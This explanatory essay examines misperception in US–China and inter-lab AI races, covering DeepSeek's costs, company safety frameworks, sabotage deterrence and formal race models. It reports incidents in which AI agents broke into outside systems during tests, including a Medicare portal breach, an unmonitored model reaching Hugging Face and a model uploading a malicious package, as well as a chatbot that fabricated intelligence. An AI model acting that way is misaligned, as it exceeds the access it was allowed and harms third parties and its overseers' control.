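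Much of the shock came from press reports that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million, when American companies were spending billions. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model from which it built R1. Training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million.

That sum covered only the final training run. DeepSeek stated plainly in its report that the figure left out earlier research and trial experiments. It also excluded salaries and what the company had paid for its chips, and it could not include the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. It was therefore misleading to compare $6 million with an American company's whole budget.

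Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered a fairer comparison that month when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's best models at the time, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On that basis, DeepSeek had trained V3 months later for several times less, while costs across the industry were already falling quickly. Amodei was arguing for tighter chip controls on China and had an interest in playing down DeepSeek's achievement, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

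The missile gap grew partly out of Soviet propaganda, but the misunderstanding about DeepSeek required no deception. The company published a true figure and explained what it left out, and people repeated the figure without the explanation. The error could push policy in opposite directions. An official who believed that $6 million was enough to produce a leading model might decide that export controls were useless, or that China was about to pull ahead and the United States had to hurry. An official who heard that the figure was misleading might dismiss DeepSeek altogether, even though its engineers had found cheaper ways to train a good model.

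### How big is the American lead?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend on how it is measured. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used ratings from people who compared chatbots' answers without knowing which model had written them. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, which suggests they were almost level. The research group Epoch AI combined many tests to measure the gap in time, and found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and by as much as fourteen. Both findings can be right, since people may like the answers of a model that is seven months behind almost as much.

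Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments looking at the same models could therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead. If each believes it would win a confrontation, both may be willing to start one.

Both estimates also leave out models that companies have not released. Suppose the best public Chinese model is seven months behind the best public American one. If American companies typically wait six months to release a model and Chinese companies wait one, the real gap is twelve months, but if the waits are reversed, it is two. An analyst would have to know how long companies in both countries wait to tell which is right, and a company can change its wait without telling anyone.

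In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations. JPMorganChase says such models could "widen capability asymmetries overnight". A Chinese analyst who relied on public models would have underestimated American AI capabilities that spring. After learning about Mythos, the same analyst might overestimate them next time by assuming that the United States had an even stronger model it hadn't released.

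RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants had to advise the US government on a Chinese AGI programme and judge whether claims about its capabilities were true. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever developed it first wanted a more aggressive response. That response would be so fast that the government would have to bypass the normal procedures in which someone might catch a mistake about the Chinese programme.

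In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make the world more stable, because a long period in which nobody knows who is close to it gives governments more chances to miscalculate. This might hold if the arrival of AGI made clear what each country had. But faster development would also leave less time to discover that an estimate was wrong, and a false estimate is most dangerous shortly before AGI arrives, when a government thinks it has one last chance to act.

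### When could an accident look like an attack?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an AI chatbot had produced its central claim. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

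According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. By the time officials checked the underlying evidence and found the error, military aircraft were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board.

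One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and the operation did stop when somebody checked. Other news organisations were repeating CNN's story, so they don't independently confirm it, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. But according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no common standard for catching them.

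The ship had nothing to do with China's AI programme, but an analyst could ask the same kind of chatbot about a Chinese data centre or a shipment of chips, and the answer would be harder to check than the contents of a ship's hold. Had the boarding gone ahead, Chinese leaders would have seen armed Americans seize a merchant ship on a false charge. If Washington had then explained that a chatbot had made up the charge, Beijing would have had little reason to believe it.

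In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government began planning tighter rules for AI.

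Australia is an American ally, so nobody there had much reason to suspect Washington of ordering the breach. If the agent had instead entered a Chinese government database, and Chinese investigators had traced it to computers run by an American company, they would have had to guess for up to three months whether the breach was an accident or espionage. Many would have guessed espionage, because governments do spy on each other this way, and a late confession from the company would then have looked like a cover story.

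Investigators would have to consider outsiders too. Schuler also reports that Anthropic had stopped an Iran-linked user from using its Claude models to gather targeting data on the US Navy. If a similar user turned an American model against China, investigators might trace the attack to an American company even though neither the company nor its government had wanted it.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes an exercise in which participants played senior members of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. Knowing who was responsible became one of the main things they needed before they could decide how to deal with other countries. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the American and Chinese leaders told their officials in May 2026 to set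 up a channel for further talks on AI. But when the Medicare breach happened a month later, even a close ally heard nothing until September.

### Why would threats of sabotage make errors worse?

A government that misjudges a rival usually spends more or tests less as a result, and it may have years to notice the mistake. It would have much less time if it had threatened to attack any rival that came close to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that great powers will make such threats, and they call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that the three expect states to launch cyberattacks on a rival's data centres, or even to bomb the computing and energy infrastructure it needs for training.

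The idea has an advantage over reassurance in that it does not require trust. If each side knows that rushing to build superintelligence would provoke an attack, it has less to gain from rushing. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the beginning, Alder gets 4 by defecting against a careful Birch and 3 by cooperating. If a threat of sabotage lowered the 4 to 2, the game would become a trust dilemma, in which both could settle on caution.

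Mutual sabotage can work only if each side can see what the other is doing. The analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that it would probably fail, partly because a state cannot detect a rival's approach to superintelligence the way it can detect a missile launch. There is no agreed threshold at which an ordinary, if ambitious, AI project becomes a bid for dominance. A government might therefore attack a project that was nowhere near the threshold or overlook one that had crossed it, and its rival might cross the threshold by accident.

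Most alarms about a rival's AI programme could be false even if intelligence agencies were usually right. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a rival is about to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the world, and that agencies would raise the alarm in 90 per cent of such years and in 5 per cent of other years. Over 1,000 years, they would raise about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so any given alarm would have only a 15 per cent chance of being correct.

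Now suppose sabotage has an even chance of stopping a real breakthrough, and retaliation would mean a loss of 100 for the attacker. If the government puts the loss from being dominated at 1,000, an attack is worthwhile only when the chance of a real breakthrough is above 20 per cent, so it should wait. If it puts that loss at 2,000, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and it should attack on every alarm, even though it knows most alarms are false. Over ten years in which the rival never came close to a breakthrough, it would then have about a 40 per cent chance of attacking at least once.

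The government in this example reasons correctly. It attacks because it fears domination so much that even a 15 per cent chance is too high, and a mistaken belief about what superintelligence can do could produce the same fear. Secrecy adds to the risk by causing more false alarms. If agencies raised a false alarm in only 1 per cent of years, the chance of a mistaken attack over the ten years would fall to about 10 per cent.

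Covert sabotage is another source of misjudgement. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* mentions secretly degrading training runs as one possible method of sabotage. Because training runs also fail for ordinary technical reasons, a company might mistake sabotage for a fault, and the attack would then deter nobody. The company might also mistake a fault for sabotage and ask its government to retaliate.

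Several critics doubt that states would carry out the threat. In the same essay, Michael Mazarr of RAND calls it not credible because neither country could strike hard enough without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that most policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. That would also be a misperception, and dangerous if it led them to neglect safety, but it would make them slower to attack.

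Root (2026), also at RAND, reaches a different result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. His model starts as a single round of a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root and Mazarr disagree about the benefits and drawbacks of sabotage, which a model has to assume and no one has tested. Despite their doubts, Rendall and colleagues think a state might accept even the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over the missiles in Cuba in 1962, if it were clear that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

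Governments could also make themselves less vulnerable to whatever the other side builds. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare its defences and its own AI industry to withstand a rival's advances, whoever is ahead. In the example above, a country that expected to lose 1,000 instead of 2,000 would need to be 20 per cent sure the alarm was correct before it attacked. A 15 per cent chance would no longer be enough, so the country could wait and find out whether the alarm was true.

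## How do AI companies break their own safety promises by mistake, or misread their rivals?

The largest AI companies each publish a safety framework that sets out the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. These frameworks are the closest thing the industry has to the shared standard in the Alder and Birch examples. Some also mention competitors, so a company's promise can change with what it believes about its rivals.

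### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI added a clause of this kind to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the framework, a High model would make a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and a Critical model could make a new kind possible. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one. But it may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released such a model without comparable ones. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

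In its announcement of the new framework, OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to that line. Read alone, the line makes OpenAI sound more willing to copy a careless rival than OpenAI's conditions would allow.

A mistaken belief about a rival could also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It bases this partly on the risk that rivals' models already pose and any public evidence of those rivals' safeguards. If a rival kept a good safeguard secret, the group could overestimate that risk and accept weaker protection at OpenAI.

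In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by Semafor from TIME).

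The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains more fully why the company withdrew a promise. If careful developers paused while others pressed on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the promise because of a forecast about its rivals.

The new policy commits Anthropic to delay only when it has good evidence about its competitors. The commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that either could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or are helping to speed up AI progress dramatically.

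| Company | What it must establish about rivals | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards, subject to the other conditions |
| Anthropic | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | It must delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
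| Anthropic | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | It must match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | It must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

Companies often know little about one another's safeguards. Under its policy, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards if it cannot find out what a rival is doing, whereas Anthropic's commitment to delay does not take effect without that information. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies, but says it would strongly consider pausing anyway. It may also argue that its models add little to the risk that others already impose. When that argument plays a major role in a decision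 to go ahead, the risk report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

Google DeepMind has been vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it did not specify a standard of evidence. It published version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The company had issued a press release for every earlier version, but this time it instead added a note about the new capability levels to a post from the previous September (Google DeepMind, 2025), which a competitor could easily have missed.

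Even a well-informed company has to compare its safeguards with those a rival describes in different terms. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of potentially critical hacking abilities. Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Someone at OpenAI could have taken this for recklessness, and someone at Anthropic could have concluded that OpenAI had lost control of its model. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Such standards would make these comparisons easier.

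OpenAI's slowdown also counts against the forecast that led Anthropic to withdraw its pledge, since a leading competitor did hold back. But the slowdown was brief, and OpenAI had a version of Astra on the market by November.

### How one false report could spread

Suppose Alder has adopted OpenAI's clause and Birch has adopted Anthropic's commitments. A third developer, Cedar, has good safeguards.

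1. Cedar releases a model with strong hacking skills and filters that block dangerous requests. A journalist gets working attack code out of it and reports that Cedar has no safeguards. The journalist had unknowingly used an account for vetted security testers, for whom Cedar turns the filters off.
2. Alder's staff use a similar account, get the same result, and think they have confirmed the report.
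3. Alder reasons that hackers can already get this help from Cedar, so weakening its own filters will barely add to the overall risk. It weakens them, though not to the point of having none, and announces the change.
4. Birch has been holding back a highly capable model because it had strong evidence that Alder and Cedar could both make good safety arguments. It no longer has that evidence, so its commitment to delay lapses and it releases the model.
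5. Cedar has not weakened anything, but it now has two less careful rivals. If it has a clause like Alder's, it can cite Alder's announcement and lower its own safeguards.

Alder believes it has met every condition, but its confirmation, its estimate of the added risk and its claim to be more careful than Cedar all depend on the same misunderstanding about the account, so that one error makes all three checks fail. Alder's announcement gives Cedar a chance to explain, but it also gives every other developer true evidence that Alder has weakened its filters.

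Birch could have ended its commitment even sooner. That commitment depends on strong evidence about every competitor, so the journalist's report might have raised enough doubt about Cedar to end it before Alder did anything.

The requirement to stay more careful than the rival limits the damage. Suppose all three developers start with safeguards worth 8 on a scale of 10, and Alder wrongly believes that Cedar's are worth 4. Alder can drop to 5 and Cedar can respond by dropping to 6, but neither can go as low as 4. If Alder then discovers its mistake, it loses its justification for weaker safeguards, and Cedar loses its own once Alder has restored them. But OpenAI's clause doesn't require the company to restore safeguards after such a discovery, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

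### Have beliefs about rivals hurried real releases?

The best example is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic a year later that rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders then told employees they had to launch one within weeks, according to people who worked there.

The rumour was true, but it did not mean that Anthropic was about to launch its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it had finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. ChatGPT had presumably helped to narrow that gap. If so, OpenAI's hurry, which came from fear of Anthropic, weakened Anthropic's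 reason to hold Claude back.

The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The journalists relied on unnamed employees to explain OpenAI's motives, and the company had other reasons to launch, such as learning how people would use a chatbot. The launch also did not break a published safety framework, because OpenAI did not have one until December 2023.

Other cases show haste more clearly than misunderstanding. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week to meet a May launch date. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners. If it did choose the date because of Google, it was acting on accurate information, since Google had announced the conference in advance. The Decoder mentions later reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A general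 wish to be first would explain the shorter reviews without any false belief about a particular rival.

### Breaches that may have been mistakes

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy. In an October 2024 entry, the company listed requirements it had not fully met in the policy's first year.

- It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, which the policy had defined ambiguously.
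- It replaced the placeholder tests of autonomous ability with ones it thought were better, but did not update the policy, as one reading of the text required.
- It left some basic techniques out of its tests, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one area, it did not design its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for, because nobody could yet predict that margin with confidence.

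Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous. The list includes an ambiguous rule, a failure of execution and a promise the company did not yet know how to keep. The missing techniques matter most because a poorly tested model can look safer than it is. The three-day delay may not have been an accident, because Anthropic says the delay allowed its teams to improve the tests. The company then extended the interval from three months to six. It defended the change as a way to avoid rushed testing, but the longer interval also made the rule easier to keep.

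In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that label, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the misalignment safeguards its safety framework required at that level, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. If the group was right, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, a Californian law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Fortune (2026) noted that the law also bars misleading statements about compliance.

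OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

Both readings have support in the framework. One column of a table lists the safeguards required for a High cybersecurity model, including those against misalignment, and does not mention autonomy. Another column explains the risk, describing a model that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI treats this explanation as limiting the requirement, while the Midas Project takes the requirement as written. A separate commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also describes cybersecurity as the only category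 that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and does not mention autonomy in that remark.

The evidence points more to an ambiguous rule than to a mistake. OpenAI did not forget the safeguards, and it did not invent its explanation in response to the accusation, because it had already explained its reading of the rule in the report it published with the model. But it clarified the rule only when it had a model to release, and it chose the less demanding reading. The wording still mattered afterwards, because a separate document that OpenAI (2026) published in May on its legal duties in California and the European Union describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

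Vague wording has also led to disputes over the commitments that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to be open about how they did so. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. In August, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google said it was keeping them. It had earlier explained the delay by calling the March release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report of its own, saying it was not a frontier model.

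The Seoul commitments set no deadline for such reports, so neither company clearly broke them. But both deliberately released a model without a report, and each relied on a label it had chosen itself.

OpenAI more plausibly made a mistake in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The company was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

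Pachocki's explanation was embarrassing, which makes it somewhat more credible, but admitting to a deliberate risk would have been more damaging. The monitoring system that OpenAI has since made mandatory for its most capable training runs increases the computing they require by about 20 per cent. A company that hoped to avoid such an increase might not have looked very hard for reasons to monitor.

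Critics thought OpenAI had missed a further duty. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that it "looks awfully like" the model had met the framework's Critical threshold, which would have required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and people can reasonably disagree about how many systems count as "many". OpenAI first designated a model as Critical in September, when it gave Astra that label in *Path to Astra*.

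Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during its own security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

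Anthropic's account supports the view that all four cases were failures of execution. The company gained nothing obvious from attacking outsiders, and it meant to isolate the tests. Its rivals made similar errors. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. However, the account comes from the company responsible, and the excuse would be weaker for any incident that happened after Anthropic learned of the misconfiguration.

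Anthropic deliberately withdrew its pledge to pause. The company announced the change on the day it took effect, gave reasons and never called it a misunderstanding. The withdrawal can still have the same effect on rivals as a breach. The commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

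### What could tell a mistake from an excuse?

A company that breaks a promise on purpose has an incentive to call it a misunderstanding, and if rivals accept that excuse too readily, the company gains by cheating. With Axelrod's payoffs, rivals could safely forgive just under one defection in three, so a company whose excuse worked half the time would benefit from cheating.

A single incident seldom shows whether a company is cheating, but a series may help. Suppose a rival starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a company is cheating. An honest company interprets ambiguous rules in its own favour half the time, and a cheating company does so 95 per cent of the time. After one self-serving interpretation, the rival should raise its estimate to 32 per cent, and after five in a row, to 86 per cent.

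But honest people also tend to prefer the reading that suits them. If honest companies settled ambiguities in their own favour 75 per cent of the time, five self-serving readings in a row would raise the chance that a company was cheating to only 45 per cent. Rivals might also hear about the self-serving readings and not the cautious ones, since a company that holds back a model because of an unclear rule rarely makes the news. OpenAI made a cautious judgement when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence, in the same release that drew the accusation.

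The timing of an explanation is more informative, because a company that settles a rule before it has a model near the threshold has less opportunity to adjust the rule to suit the model. Anthropic published its 2024 list as part of its own review, and in April 2026 it corrected another ambiguity after readers pointed it out. Its policy had described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, and Anthropic chose the first meaning. In July it revised the definition again, admitting that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

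Rivals can also look at what a company does after it admits a mistake. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI accepted extra computing costs and paused training for about two weeks, which a company that only wanted to save money would have avoided if it could. These steps are better evidence of an honest mistake than an apology is, although public anger can push a company that cheated on purpose to do the same. OpenAI also said it would rewrite its framework. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working out how to codify its new practices. If the new rules permit what the old ones prohibited, rivals will have reason to doubt the apology.

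The most direct evidence would be what people inside the company wrote before anyone accused them. Pachocki's explanation would be much stronger if OpenAI's engineers had recorded a low estimate of the model's abilities before the test, but it would no longer be believable if somebody had asked for monitoring and a manager had refused because of the cost. Competitors can't normally see such records, so they would have to rely on outside investigators or a legal duty to report.

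## Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

Mathematical models of AI races suggest that when developers race because they misjudge each other, more openness can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on what they learn. A developer that learns it is far ahead has less reason to cut corners on safety, but one that learns its rival is right behind has more reason to do so than it had while it was guessing.

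### What happens when everyone knows who is ahead?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and later work builds on its model.

Each team has a random capability level between zero and a maximum. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

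In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on its enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if enmity is 1, it thinks a rival's success is no better than a disaster.

Suppose Alder and Birch know each other's capabilities, Alder is 0.4 ahead, and enmity is 0.8. In equilibrium, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so Alder chooses 0.5. Birch could overtake Alder by cutting its own safety level below 0.1, but winning would then be worth less than 0.1 to it. Letting Alder win is worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so Birch has no reason to try. If Alder were any more careful, Birch could win with a smaller cut to its own safety level and would do better by trying. If Alder's lead were only 0.1, it would choose a safety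 level of 0.125, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 87.5 per cent.

If each team knows only its own capability, it cannot respond to the size of the gap. A strong team assumes it is probably ahead and takes more care, while a weak one takes more risks. With two teams, each team's safety level is its capability divided by the sum of 1 and the enmity, capped at 1.

### Which effect is stronger?

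If capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. The table gives the chance of disaster for three possible pairs of capabilities.

| Alder's capability | Birch's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 1.6 | 1.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 70% | 50% |

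Openness makes the race safer whenever the follower has less than half the leader's capability, which happens half the time if capabilities are drawn at random. But averaged over all possible pairs, openness raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent. A close race can push the leader's safety level down to 0, but a lead of 1.2 makes the leader no safer than a lead of 1, because at 1 it already takes every precaution. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, no lead could exceed 1, and the gains and losses in safety would cancel out.

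Openness is safer when enmity is lower, because a leader then needs a smaller lead to be fully careful. The next table shows the average chance of disaster in four kinds of race, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
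| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With an enmity of 0.5, openness lowers the risk when the maximum capability is 1 and raises it when the maximum is 4. A higher maximum makes skill matter more than corner-cutting, which makes every race safer, but it helps more when capabilities are private. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Doubling the maximum halves each team's chance of being weak, so it cuts the chance that both are weak to a quarter of what it was. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from the two teams being close in capability, and doubling the maximum only halves the chance of that.

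Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that does not know whether it is ahead gives itself an even chance of beating a single rival. Cutting safety would improve those odds only a little, and would add risk to a race that it may be winning anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this condition, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies can now compare their public models on shared tests, so they could hardly return to that level of ignorance.

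With five teams, one is usually close behind the leader, so the risk is high whatever the teams know about capabilities, and secrecy does little to reduce it.

### What if the better team can lose?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model and apply it to two states. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a lead counts. At a decisiveness of 0, each state has an even chance of winning, whatever its score. A state whose score is 0.1 higher has a 65 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 6 and an 88 per cent chance at 20.

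States are less tempted to cut corners when luck affects who wins, because a small gain in speed no longer guarantees victory. For two states that know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 1, the model implies these chances of disaster.

| Decisiveness | The states are level | One state is 0.5 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 80% | 58% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 50% |

It is therefore much worse for two states to discover that they are level when the race is decisive. When Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public capabilities were safer than private ones up to a decisiveness of about 6, and more dangerous above it. But with the same enmity and maximum capability and no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49.5 per cent whether capabilities are public or private. In this example, making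 capabilities public increases the risk only in races that are fairly decisive but still leave some room for luck.

Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, physicists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much sooner extra effort would produce one. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had much better estimates and could forecast roughly when a bomb would be ready. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States then spent heavily on speed and gave relatively less attention to safety. On this reasoning, rivals should share what they know about their capabilities early and stop sharing near the end. But they would have to agree on when the end was near, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness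 is hard to measure.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to illustrate both effects. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States revived its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, but it kept them secret, and no rival raced to match it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American missile build-up of the 1960s by credibly revealing how few missiles it had, although the build-up continued after the United States learned the truth. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

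Both models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, which makes AI races look safer than they are. Models from four companies broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, and those companies cannot all have been in the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are more dangerous when the loser's safety matters too, whatever the states know about each other. A careful state then protects itself from only part of the danger, so it has less reason to take precautions. If both states contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 1 and neither knows its own capability, each chooses a safety level half as high as it would if only the winner's safety mattered. The exception is a state that would have had more safety than it needed.

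### What can a safety warning tell a rival?

In both models, what the racers know is fixed in advance. In practice, a developer can often choose what to reveal, and may have a good reason to publish something that also informs its rivals. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, it announced that the model had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped other organisations fix the flaws, but competitors also learned that such a model was possible and that Anthropic had one.

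Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analyses this problem using two labs, Alder and Birch. Suppose Alder runs a safety test and finds proof of a dangerous capability. It can publish a warning that lets defenders patch their software. The warning contains nothing about Alder's overall progress, but Birch knows that advanced projects are more likely to turn up such dangers. Birch must decide whether to bring forward its next training run. It has a reason to do so because the warning suggests that Alder may be ahead, but it also has a reason to hold back because the warning confirms that rushing is dangerous.

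In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of the labs that find the danger have reached an advanced stage. Birch gains from accelerating only if it thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that Alder has reached that stage. If every lab had to report what it found, Birch would always accelerate after a warning.

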